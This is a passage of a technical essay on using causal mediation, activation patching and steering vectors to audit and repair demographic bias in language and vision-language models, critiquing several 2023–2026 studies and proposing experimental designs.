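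We also cannot find the effect of one multiple by dividing the effect of 40 multiples by 40. If 40 multiples change 95% of decisions, division gives 2.4% for one multiple, but the true figure could be zero. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed activations in an early layer of six models and measured how much the activations near the end changed. Pushes below a threshold size had little effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) had earlier described regions of activation space in which small changes barely affect the output, with sharp boundaries between them.

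Even one multiple can take a model outside its natural states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a small invented circuit that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class-B inputs makes the circuit classify both as A:

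| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class-A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second class-A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either class-B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First class-B input + difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second class-B input + difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The first edited input reaches class A through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The second reaches it through unit 1, as a natural class-A input does. An experimenter who looked only at the classes would count both as successes.

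*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar problem in a language model. The experimenters tried to move its predictions from a bell curve centred on 300 to one centred on 500 by adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The predictions reached 500 but were spread much too widely.

Requiring every edited activation to match a natural one exactly would be too strict. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding any multiple of a difference of averages almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can produce. The set of possible prompts is countable, so their activations occupy only countably many points in a continuous space, and a shifted point almost never lands on another of them. The practical question is whether the edited activation is close enough for the later layers to process it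 like a natural one, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Grant and colleagues add that a departure from natural activations can be harmless if it does not affect the later layers.

### An experiment at the natural size

A much smaller edit would estimate the IDIE among the exposed. Let Z be an activation's position along the direction of μ at layer 24, and compute that direction from a separate set of applications. Then:

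1. Run each of the 1,500 financial profiles with all 15 White and all 15 Black names, and record Z.
2. Take one Black-named application per profile and run it again, replacing Z with a random draw from the White-named runs of the same profile.
3. Run the same application once more, this time drawing Z from the Black-named runs of that profile.
4. Subtract the approval rate in step 3 from the rate in step 2.

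The difference is the effect in Rytgaard and colleagues' Lemma 1. Step 3 is needed because shuffling the values can itself change the approval rate. Every inserted value comes from an application with the same finances, but it may still form a new combination with the rest of the activation. Subtracting μ once from each Black-named activation would approximate this with less computation, but it would match only the averages.

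The whole experiment needs 48,000 short runs. If the edit changes as few decisions as swapping the names did, the estimate will be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Also recording the strength of the preference for approval could reveal smaller effects.

Tripathy and Buckmann believe that Gemma retains the racial difference but suppresses its influence on decisions. If they are right, this experiment should give a result near zero, even though 40 multiples can turn nearly every approval into a denial.

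### When a zero gap hides two effects

Equal approval rates do not guarantee an IDIE of zero, because an effect through the representation could cancel an effect by another route. Suppose that an experimenter found these approval rates:

| Name in the application | Race representation | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | As with Black names | 27% |
| Black | As with White names | 30% |
| White | As with White names | 27% |

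The representation lowers approval for Black names by 3 points (27 − 30), and the name raises it by 3 points through other parts of the model (30 − 27). The total gap is zero, but the IDIE among the exposed is +3 points, because shifting the representation would raise the group's approval rate from 27% to 30%. Removing the racial difference in the representation, for instance with a midpoint edit, could therefore create an approval gap.

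"Percent mediated" is the mediated effect divided by the total effect, which here would mean dividing −3 by 0. The percentage is also unstable when the gap is small. With Gemma's recorded gap of −0.13 points and the same mediated effect of −3, it would be about 2,250%. If Gemma had instead approved only the Black name in 12 pairs and only the White name in 10, it would be about −2,250%. Reversing a two-pair difference would change the result by about 4,500 percentage points, even with the same mediated effect.

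Such cancellations also occur in research on people. In *Parents and Children During the COVID-19 Lockdown*, one characteristic of parents had a direct effect of −0.18 and an indirect effect of 0.20 on their children's emotional well-being. The total was 0.02, so the percentage mediated would be 1,000%. *manymome*, a software package for mediation analysis, calculates the percentage only when all the effects have the same sign. Even then, the percentage is unstable in small samples. Reporting the direct and indirect effects in percentage points avoids these problems.

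Tripathy and Buckmann's results don't show that effects cancel in Gemma. But the résumé-scoring audit described earlier found such cancellations, so it is worth testing for them in Gemma.

### Information that a model hardly uses

A simpler explanation for equal treatment is that a model represents group membership but makes little use of it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested this with Mistral-7B, an open model, on a different task, predicting how Americans in various groups answer survey questions. The exposure is the group the prompt describes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The covariates are the survey question and the rest of the prompt, the mediator is a set of activations, and the outcome is the predicted distribution of answers.

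Earlier work had shown that a group's opinions can be read from a model's activations. Robbani asked whether groups with similar opinions also have similar activations. For 169 groups, Robbani compared the distances between their activations with the distances between their real answers to Pew Research Center surveys. After correcting for the choice of the best of many locations in the model, the rank correlation reached 0.63 for combinations of age and party. It was only 0.21 to 0.32 for combinations of race and religion.

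Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt barely moved the predictions closer to the new group's real answers. The average improvement was about 0.004, against a total error of about 0.37. That is under 2% of the error, and the figure for an instruction-tuned version of Mistral was 3.9%. This measure counts only movement towards the real answers, so the predictions may have changed more in other directions. In one example, two age groups differed by 11 percentage points in the survey, but swapping the age in the prompt moved the prediction by only 1.7.

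Robbani then patched activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, replacing those of all 32 attention heads in a layer at the word that gave the identity. The effect was clearest for race and political ideology, at layer 11. The patch there produced 42% of the effect of changing the whole identity (p = 0.002), although the model's arrangement of these groups was among the least faithful. For education and income, which the model arranged much more faithfully, no single layer had a clear effect.

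For religion and party, patching layer 11 achieved 170% of the effect of the full swap. Chance could easily explain this estimate, and the full effect was only 0.002, so the percentage again comes from dividing by a number close to zero. Robbani also reports that scaling the patches beyond their natural size backfired instead of strengthening the effect.

The patching tests used one model and only 12 pairs of groups for each combination of attributes. They measured the probabilities of answer letters, but group identity might matter more in free text. Changing one layer at a time could miss information that the model stores in several layers. But the results show that a faithful representation can have little influence on the output. The growing difference in Gemma's activations is therefore weak evidence that race affects its mortgage decisions.

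### Auditing with steering vectors

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require AI vendors to show that adding demographic difference vectors doesn't systematically change decisions. A test with 40 multiples could fail a model whose representation of race has no effect on real applicants. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, had proposed a more restrained audit in January. They first remove an activation's own component along the gender or race direction, then add a chosen amount:

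```
new activation = neutral activation + λ × v,     λ from −1 to 1
```

They scale v so that this range covers the concept strengths the model shows on validation texts. They then run each prompt with 11 values of λ and fit a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the model's sensitivity to the concept.

One of their tests uses 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset. The exposure is gender, the covariates are the other details of the application, and the outcome is the probability that the model rates the applicant a bad credit risk. The table compares the slope with two ordinary audits, one that states the applicant's gender and one that adds a name that US records list for only one sex. Negative numbers mean the model rates men as worse risks.

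| Model | Stated gender: female minus male (points) | Names: female minus male (points) | Steering slope (points per unit of λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

Cyberey and colleagues argue that the names reveal a bias that steering detected but stating the gender did not. This is plausible for Llama and the finance model, Fin-Llama3. However, Llama's gap shrinks from 4.26 to 1.26 points when they expand the set from names used for only one sex to include names that are at least 90% male or female. The added names still clearly suggest a gender, so such a steep drop suggests that the names used for only one sex may be unusual in other ways.

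The slope and the gap also measure different things. To convert one into the other, we need to know how far apart the groups are on the λ scale:

```
gap through the direction ≈ slope × (average λ of women − average λ of men)
```

If stating "female" instead of "male" moved Llama's activations by only 0.135 units, a slope of −5.11 points per unit would give a gap of −0.69 points, which is what the first audit found. The two results would then be consistent, and −5.11 would be the effect of a one-unit shift, a stronger gender signal than the word "female" provides.

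Limiting λ to a range the model has shown is much better than adding 40 multiples, but the range comes from other texts. For gender, these were sentences ChatGPT wrote to reflect common stereotypes. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that such texts may not represent the inputs in a real audit. The choice of texts can also change the result considerably. In a simulated criminal trial, the slope for race in Saul-7B, a legal model, was 19.7 percentage points per unit with a vector from one source and 4.6 with a vector from another, though the two vectors also came from different layers and had different scales.

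An auditor could reduce this dependence by recording where each group's real applications fall along the direction and using those values instead of sweeping λ from −1 to 1.

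## Gender cues in vision-language models: mediation and repair

An auditor who finds that a layer has a large effect on a gap may want to repair the model at that layer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such effects predict where a repair will work. They estimated how much of a model's response to gender ran through each layer, then weakened six layers one at a time and measured the change in a bias score. The estimated effects were only weakly correlated with the changes in the score (r = 0.33).

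A vision-language model answers questions about images. A vision encoder turns the image into activations, and a connector passes them to a language model, which processes them together with the question. Zhao and colleagues' six main models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, and they also studied MiniCPM-V 2.6 and InternVL3.5. They took 500 examples from each of two photo collections and asked the models questions such as whether there was a female doctor in the photo.

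The exposure A is the gender in the question, coded 0 if it matches the person in the photo and 1 if it doesn't. The covariates are the photo and the occupation, which stay the same. The mediator is a layer's activation, and the outcome is how strongly the model favours "yes". The method follows Vig and colleagues' work on GPT-2.

Asking about the wrong gender lowered the outcome by 0.116 in the smaller LLaVA-1.5. Zhao and colleagues treat this total effect as gender bias, but a model should answer "no" when the photo shows a male doctor and the question asks about a female one. On a probability scale, a perfect model would have a total effect of −1. A repair that removed the effect would leave the model unable to tell men from women. To measure bias, one could compare how often the model misidentifies men and women in the same occupation.

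### Six layers and one correlation

For the repair test, Zhao and colleagues scaled down the MLP weights in a single layer at a time of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The table gives the results for a scaling factor of 0.7.

| Layer | Indirect effect | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, first | −0.038 | +0.043 |
| Language, middle | −0.069 | +0.003 |
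| Language, last | −0.076 | +0.182 |
| Vision, first | −0.039 | +0.183 |
| Vision, middle | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Vision, last | −0.040 | +0.161 |

The middle language layer had the second-largest indirect effect, yet weakening it did almost nothing. With only six layers, though, a correlation of 0.33 has a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.66 to 0.90. The values in the table also don't reproduce that correlation; they give about −0.18 between the size of the indirect effect and the change in the score.

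The changes in the score are hard to interpret too. Multiplying the last vision layer's weights by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 always changed the score by exactly 0.161. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the edit may not have reached that layer, but then the score shouldn't have changed. Something else may have raised it by about 0.16, possibly when the other vision layers were edited as well.

They count a rise in the score as a reduction in bias. But their formula defines the score as the average probability of "yes" to the wrong-gender question, so a rise should mean more mistakes. They also warn that weakening the vision encoder may simply make the model worse at processing images. The experiment therefore gives no reason to trust indirect effects as a guide to repair, but it is too small and unclear to show that they are a bad guide.

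### Which mediator did the edit set?

Zhao and colleagues define the mediator as a single number. They take the layer's activation at the last position and project it onto the first principal component, the axis along which the activations vary most. The edit, however, replaces the whole layer's activations with a blend:

```
new activations = 0.4 × activations under the matching question
                + 0.6 × activations under the mismatched question
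```

The single number and the whole layer are different mediators, and they gave different results. The single number had the same distribution under both questions, so three standard ways of estimating the natural indirect effect from recorded data all gave about zero. (The main tables contradict this, listing natural effects of −0.04 to −0.08 for the same model.) The whole-layer blend did change the answers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model can represent gender without spontaneously using it. But changing the gender in the question also changed the answers, which it could do only through the activations. A simpler explanation is that the single number didn't capture the gender cue, perhaps because the activations vary more between photos than between the two questions.

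The labels "natural" and "forced" obscure how closely the two effects are related. If the edit replaced a whole layer with its values from the matching question, instead of stopping at 40%, it would give that layer's natural indirect effect. If the two questions were also equally long, this effect would equal the total effect at every layer of the language model, as with GPT-2. The differences between the language layers therefore come from stopping at 40%. They reflect how sharply the answer responds to a partial change at each depth, not how much of the effect passes through that layer.

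The vision layers raise another doubt. In LLaVA, the vision encoder processes the photo without seeing the question, so its activations are identical under both questions and blending them should change nothing. InstructBLIP's vision layers did have almost no effect in the main test. But in the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the vision layers had effects of about −0.04, a third of the total, so the edit there must have changed something besides the gender cue.

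The reported effects also depend on how Zhao and colleagues reduced a layer's activation to a single number. In one test, the middle language layer had an effect of −0.111 when they used the principal component and about −0.001 when they used the activation's length. The effect of replacing the whole layer can't depend on this choice, so that test must have used a different procedure.

These problems make the percentage mediated, which Zhao and colleagues call the "contribution ratio", hard to use. In the last language layer of the larger LLaVA-1.5, the indirect effect was −0.165, the direct effect +0.017 and the total −0.148, giving a ratio of 111%. In the smaller InstructBLIP, a vision layer had an indirect effect of −0.27 and a total effect of −0.04 for questions about skin and hair that named no occupation, giving a ratio of more than 600%. Zhao and colleagues rightly call such ratios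 a matter of arithmetic.

### One value, three outputs

Naming a single direction and editing only that direction would avoid the mismatch between the stated mediator and the edit. It would not settle what the edit does, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output:

```
h₁ = x      h₂ = 0      h₃ = x
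output = 2h₂ + h₃
```

Nothing reads h₁. Unit h₂ could change the output but is 0 for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The signal travels through h₃. Suppose that a researcher chooses Z = h₁ + h₂ as the mediator, which is a position along the diagonal between the first two units. In every normal run Z equals the input, so it looks like a perfect representation of it. The researcher now runs the network on the input 1 and sets Z to 5, the value it would have for the input 5. There are many ways to do this:

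| Edit | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change h₁ only | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Change both equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Change h₂ only | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

"Set Z to 5" therefore has no single effect, so the intervention is not well defined. Ordinary patching along a direction changes both units equally. It produces exactly the output that the input 5 would have produced, so Z appears to carry the signal. But it does this by moving part of a difference in h₁, which does not affect the network's output, into h₂, which is normally inactive.

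A researcher can make the intervention well defined by specifying the equal change. The estimate would then correctly describe the effect of that change, but not how the network normally works. The same was true of the lottery for heart medication.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. They used distributed alignment search, the method Nguyen and Tan used for race, to look for a direction that represents which name comes first. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and separately the running total that the layers pass on. The table shows how much each patch reduced the log-odds of the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the log-odds favour the wrong name on average.

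| What the patch replaces | In the MLP | In the running total |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without its mostly unread part | 13% | 128% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

In the running total, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, an analyst would report a large effect if they named the direction as the mediator, but a small effect of the opposite sign if they named the whole MLP activation. The MLP has 3,072 numbers but passes on only 768, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on later layers, and a search can easily find a direction that uses them. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

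Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They show that removing the part of a direction that the output weights ignore is an unreliable test, because it also rejects h₃, which carries the signal in the tiny network. When the output weights combine h₃ with h₂, they ignore part of h₃'s direction, and without that part the same patch raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer log-odds because several components often share a task, and an important one may not change the answer on its own.

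Wu and colleagues are right about the removal test, but their objection doesn't apply to the last row of the table, which matters more for a group gap. If replacing a whole component with its values from the other group changes nothing, a direction inside it may be a useful control, but the component doesn't mediate the gap. Comparing the direction with the whole component takes little compute and would have improved Zhao and colleagues' study.

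A partial remedy is to keep edited activations closer to natural ones. Grant and colleagues penalized departures from natural activations when searching for a direction. In a model with 7 billion weights, the penalty reduced these departures without making the edits less accurate.

### When different directions do the same job

Recent work has also found the reverse problem, that different edits can have the same effect. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out that adding a direction that has no effect on later layers to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged, at least for small edits. Infinitely many vectors therefore fit the same behaviour. They also computed vectors for five traits in two ways and compared them. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine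 of −0.54, where −1 means exactly opposite), but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Interpreting this result requires knowing how much each vector changed sentiment, because two vectors that both had little effect would also differ little.

A result from Shih and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, because their vectors clearly worked. In Qwen, the past-tense vector produced 54% of the gain from patching, while a vector for a different task, rescaled to the same length, produced 67%. In Llama, the other directions they tried had little effect or made results worse. So success with one vector doesn't show whether its direction matters, and researchers need to try others of equal length.

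In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say that such experiments identify a control handle, a component that can be changed to change the behaviour. The model may still produce the behaviour without that component, and changing other components may work equally well. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as meaning more than the evidence supported.

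### Neurons linked to race cues

Single neurons are easier to specify than directions, but they rarely represent only race. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched the last four layers of three language models for neurons aligned with a classifier's directions for racial groups, then checked which words each neuron promotes. One of the "Asian" neurons in Llama promotes Chinese surnames and another promotes "Beijing" and "China". A "Black" neuron promotes "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Jazz", while one in Qwen promotes "racism" and "segregation". Changing these neurons would change how the model handles geography, language and stereotypes as well as race.

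Hu and colleagues tested the neurons on sentences from clinical notes that mention a patient's language or country but not their race. The exposure is the patient's recorded race, the mediator is a group of neurons, and the outcome is the race the model infers, with no covariates. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen did so 27 times, while Mistral's most common error was labelling White patients as Black, which it did 16 times.

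To correct these errors, Hu and colleagues forced the neurons for the wrong label to strongly negative values, multiplying positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5. They did this separately for "direct" neurons, found from explicit mentions of race, and "indirect" neurons, found from mentions of language or country. Forcing the direct neurons eliminated the wrong label in all three models. The answers became correct in all of Qwen's cases, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. Forcing the indirect neurons removed only part of the error. When they multiplied by 20 instead of 5, Qwen gave no usable answer in 63% of cases.

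Hu and colleagues conclude that substantial bias remains after such edits, which fits the results for the indirect neurons better than those for the direct ones. But the success with the direct neurons is less impressive than it looks, because with only three labels, suppressing "Asian" for White patients whom the model had called Asian leaves a good chance of the right answer. The same edit might make the model mislabel Asian patients, so a fair test would include them.

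When Llama mislabelled White patients as Asian, its direct "Asian" neurons already had a negative average activation (−0.59), so on average they were pushing against that label. Making them more negative suppressed the label and corrected the mistake, even though the neurons as a group hadn't been causing it. The edit's success therefore doesn't explain the original error.

### From a diagnostic edit to a repair

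A diagnostic patch replaces a value in one run without changing the weights. Scaling a layer's weights, as Zhao and colleagues did, changes how the layer computes its values for every input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats patching and weight scaling as different kinds of intervention. Retraining can change many layers at once, including those that use the mediator.

Other studies have found that the best place to patch may not be the best place to edit. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied models that name a former office-holder when asked who holds a post now, but name the right person if the question includes a date. Patching in the activation from the dated question changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases at the best layer. They also built a steering vector from the same contrast. In Mistral, adding this vector at the best layer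 for patching corrected 32% of the errors, while adding it at an early layer, where patching did almost nothing, corrected 45%.

A popular method overwrites a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, by making a small change to the weights of one MLP. Others had found that this works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, and Makelov and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They show that in many layers the weight change is nearly equivalent to an edit along one direction, and that this edit stops working once they remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore. The weight change can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

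Patching can still help to choose where to steer. In audio-generation models, *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a steering method worked better when confined to the layers found by patching. The same restriction lowered the score of a weight-editing method by at least a fifth. Patching may therefore be a better guide to where to edit when the edit resembles the patch.

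Once a repaired model exists, researchers can measure how much of the improvement ran through the mediator. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) describes a suitable technique, which copies one layer's activations between a base model and a version trained on human preferences while both process the same text. Applied to a repair, it splits the change in two:

```
change through Z   =  old model with the repaired model's Z  −  old model
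remaining change   =  repaired model  −  old model with the repaired model's Z
```

Suppose 6% of the old model's answers to exposed users are harmful. Copying Z from the retrained model into the old model lowers this to 5%, and the retrained model's rate is 3%. One percentage point of the improvement then came through Z, and two came from other changes. A diagnostic edit made before the retraining could have predicted at most the one point, and only if it moved Z in the same way. Putting the old Z into the retrained model instead might give a different split, because the later layers may now use Z differently.

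Neither part shows how the repair affected other behaviour. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one targeted bias can make others worse. A test of the repair should therefore include other groups, as well as ordinary questions about what is in the photo.

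## Users who write differently: estimating the effect on harmful outputs

In most of the language-model experiments described so far, the experimenter wrote the prompts and changed only a name, a pronoun or a phrase between groups. Real users write their own messages, so groups of users can differ in what they ask as well as how they ask it. These groups resemble the Danish heart patients in this respect, except that here an experimenter can set the mediator.

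### Hedges and tag questions

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, came close to this situation by starting from real messages. They took 427 requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version contained more of the features linguists associate with women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives, and "we" in place of "I". The other was more direct. A request for a visa letter began "Could you possibly help us out" in the first version and "Write a cover letter" in the second. The exposure is the women-associated style, the covariates are the content of the original request, and the outcomes are the complexity and formality of the reply.

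The four models they tested tended to answer the women-associated versions in slightly plainer and less formal language. In one run, GPT-4's job applications had an average US school grade level of about 13.3 for the women-associated versions and 13.7 for the others, and its emails averaged 9.6 and 9.9. Van Koevering and Field also describe the replies as shorter, but the word counts differed clearly only for GPT-4's emails, and even those did not differ clearly when they repeated the experiment with added names.

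Plain language may improve an email, and it isn't a harm in itself. A small test gives a more direct sign of disadvantage. GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of the resulting documents and usually found no difference in the writers' competence, but it favored the document from the direct request in 25 pairs and the other document in 11.

The rewriting also made some prompts less realistic. Human raters scored the direct versions about as realistic as genuine prompts (4.3 and 4.4 out of 5), but scored the women-associated versions only 3.4. Those versions of the email requests contained nine hedges on average, while only about 5% of real WildChat prompts contained any. Part of the gap may be a reaction to odd text rather than to style. A paraphrase baseline like the one Yang and colleagues used for gender swaps would help to separate these effects.

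Van Koevering and Field checked whether the models were just imitating the style of the request. The complexity of a prompt explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply, and usually much less, which they take as evidence against imitation. But the difference between the two versions makes up only a small part of that variation, so imitation could account for the whole difference and still explain little of the variation.

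Classifiers trained on the activations of a small Llama model with 28 layers told the two versions apart with 96% accuracy after the first layer and 99% at layer 5. On the embeddings that enter the first layer, the classifiers did no better than chance, which is strange because the two versions use different words.

In another experiment, Van Koevering and Field told the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name. The name had no clear effect on the replies, and classifiers identified its gender with at most 72% accuracy, again at layer 5. They suggest that name and style may share a mechanism, but two features can peak at the same layer without sharing one. They also describe these two as largely separate within that layer.

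To test which layers matter, they patched activations from the direct version into the run of the women-associated version, one layer at a time. They measured the change in next-token probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was about 6.5 when they patched the early layers and fell to 5.4 by layer 22. They conclude that the early layers contribute most.

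This measure counts any change in the next token, whether or not it makes the reply more complex or formal. Its size is also hard to interpret without knowing the divergence between the two unedited prompts. If the prompts were equally long, replacing a layer's entire state would give exactly that divergence at every layer, as with GPT-2. The decline must therefore come from something else about the patch, perhaps how it aligned prompts of different lengths. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap in formality any layer carries.

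Steering at layer 5 along the difference between the two styles worked only within a narrow range of strengths. At a strength of 15 in the women-associated direction, the output became full of hedges. The same strength in the other direction produced formatting errors, and at 30 in either direction the model repeated single words.

### What the model takes a user to know

A user's writing style could affect a model's answer by changing how knowledgeable the user seems. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied this possible mediator in two Gemma models and one Llama model. They defined an expertise direction as the average difference in activations between expert statements and statements such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", and an activation's expertise score as its position along that direction.

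The prompts were 2,000 work questions from 20 occupations, each followed by a sentence in which the user stated a trait such as race, gender or income level. These statements often shifted the expertise score. The smaller Gemma model gave higher scores to users who called themselves White or Black than to those who called themselves Hispanic or Asian, while the larger one gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, but it was higher for users with high incomes.

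Adding the expertise direction to the activations raised the reading level, so the direction can influence answers. But Fuentes and Mueller added five times the difference between experts and novices, and subtracted up to ten times that difference. Estimating the indirect effect requires inserting the score of one demographic group into the runs of another, which they did not do. Race changed the reading level only slightly, which suggests that the indirect effect would be small too, unless an effect through another route cancels it.

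Fuentes and Mueller repeated the analysis on the résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used. Steering the smaller Gemma model in one direction raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and steering it in the other lowered the rate to 25%. Fuentes and Mueller say that the signals behind these decisions differ between demographic groups, but their appendix reports no significant differences in the expertise scores. In the smaller Gemma model, the four group averages lay between 34.9 and 35.1. Recorded scores are also a poor substitute for an intervention. In the Llama model, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, yet adding the expertise direction made the model accept more people.

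### Dialects and user names

Research on dialect gives a stronger reason to study how users write, not only what they say about themselves. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarizes the best-known result, published by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in 2024. Language models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes when a text mentioned that someone was African American, but made negative judgments when only the dialect suggested it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

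Later studies extended this work to other settings. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) examined housing-related judgments about speakers of Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and found bias related to both race and the prestige of a variety. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) used tweets with the same intent in two dialects. The bias grew when a model received both tweets together, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects. Additional training reduced the bias for some traits, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

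These studies mostly concern how a model characterizes a speaker, but Haq and Saldías studied the responses the speaker receives. They had two open models continue Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The user either stated an identity ("I'm Black Male") or wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals. Writing in dialect reduced refusals to almost none and brought the answers closer to the original Wikipedia text, but the answers were also more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion.

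Whether dialect speakers were better or worse off therefore depends on which outcome counts as harm. The exposure is also narrow, because each dialect appeared in only one fixed instruction. The African American English version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and another sentence in the same dialect might have had a different effect. Haq and Saldías wrote the instructions with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic descriptions. They present the results as responses to dialect signals, which may differ from responses to native speakers' messages.

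Names are a simpler signal, and OpenAI found subtle but systematic differences in how ChatGPT answered users with different names. Its 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models describes a newer test with more than 600 requests. The user first gives a name that is more common among men or women, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. GPT-4o rates whether the responses differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype.

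OpenAI chose requests that produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. It considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the everyday rate. That factor may not be right for a newer model, which could have problems with different requests.

The test also defines harm as a difference between responses to two names. That works for a paired audit, but the IDIE among the exposed needs a separate outcome for each user. If a woman asks for a fairytale and gets one about a princess, the rating depends on what a man would have received. A study of real messages needs a kind of harm that a rater can recognize in a single response, such as dangerous medical advice or an insulting assumption about the user.

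### A design for real messages

Suppose one group of users gets harmful answers to health questions more often than another, and an engineer suspects that the expertise score contributes to the difference. The following experiment would estimate the IDIE among the exposed.

1. Recruit users who agree to share the first message of a conversation, and ask them which group they belong to. Set A = 1 for the group that gets more harmful answers.
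2. Write down what counts as a harmful answer. Raters then apply this definition without knowing the user's group or whether anyone edited the run.
3. Choose the covariates W, for example the topic of the question.
4. Find the expertise direction u with a separate set of texts, and fix the layer.
5. Run every message unedited. Record the answer and the average position Z of the message along u.
6. For each value of W, collect the Z values of the unexposed users' messages. These are an estimate of the distribution that the shift should produce.
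7. Run each exposed user's message again, replacing its Z with a random draw from the unexposed messages with the same W.
8. Run it once more as a placebo, this time drawing from the exposed messages with the same W.
9. Subtract the rate of harmful answers in step 8 from the rate in step 7.

The unexposed users' messages run only once, without edits. Their answers measure the original gap, and their Z values supply the draws.

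Asking people about their group is better than guessing it from their text, because a dialect classifier would pick out the users who write most distinctively. That would exaggerate the difference in Z and reduce the overlap between the groups. The experiment uses first messages because later ones depend on the model's earlier answers.

Step 7 has to work for messages of different lengths, so the experimenter can't copy activations position by position. A simpler edit moves every position of the message by the same amount:

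```
Z    = average of ⟨v_t, u⟩ over all positions t in the message
v_t′ = v_t + (z* − Z) u        at every position t
```

Here v_t is the activation at position t, z* is the drawn value, and u has length 1. The new average equals z*, and nothing changes in the directions perpendicular to u at that layer. Inserting a message's own Z should leave the answer unchanged, which is a quick test of the code.

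The exposure may affect the ratings in step 2. Haq and Saldías cite evidence that automated harm detectors treat text resembling African American English differently, so a grader that sees the user's message could rate the same answer differently for the two groups. It is safer to show the grader the answer with a neutral paraphrase of the request, and to compare a sample of its ratings with those of people who know the dialect.

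The table gives invented results for 4,000 exposed users. The last column weights the two topics by their share of the exposed group's messages, which is 40% for medication and 60% for other health questions.

| Run | Harmful answers, medication | Harmful answers, other health | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed users, unedited | 6.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Exposed users, unedited | 9.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
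| Exposed users, draws from exposed (placebo) | 9.5% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| Exposed users, draws from unexposed | 7.5% | 3.5% | 5.1% |

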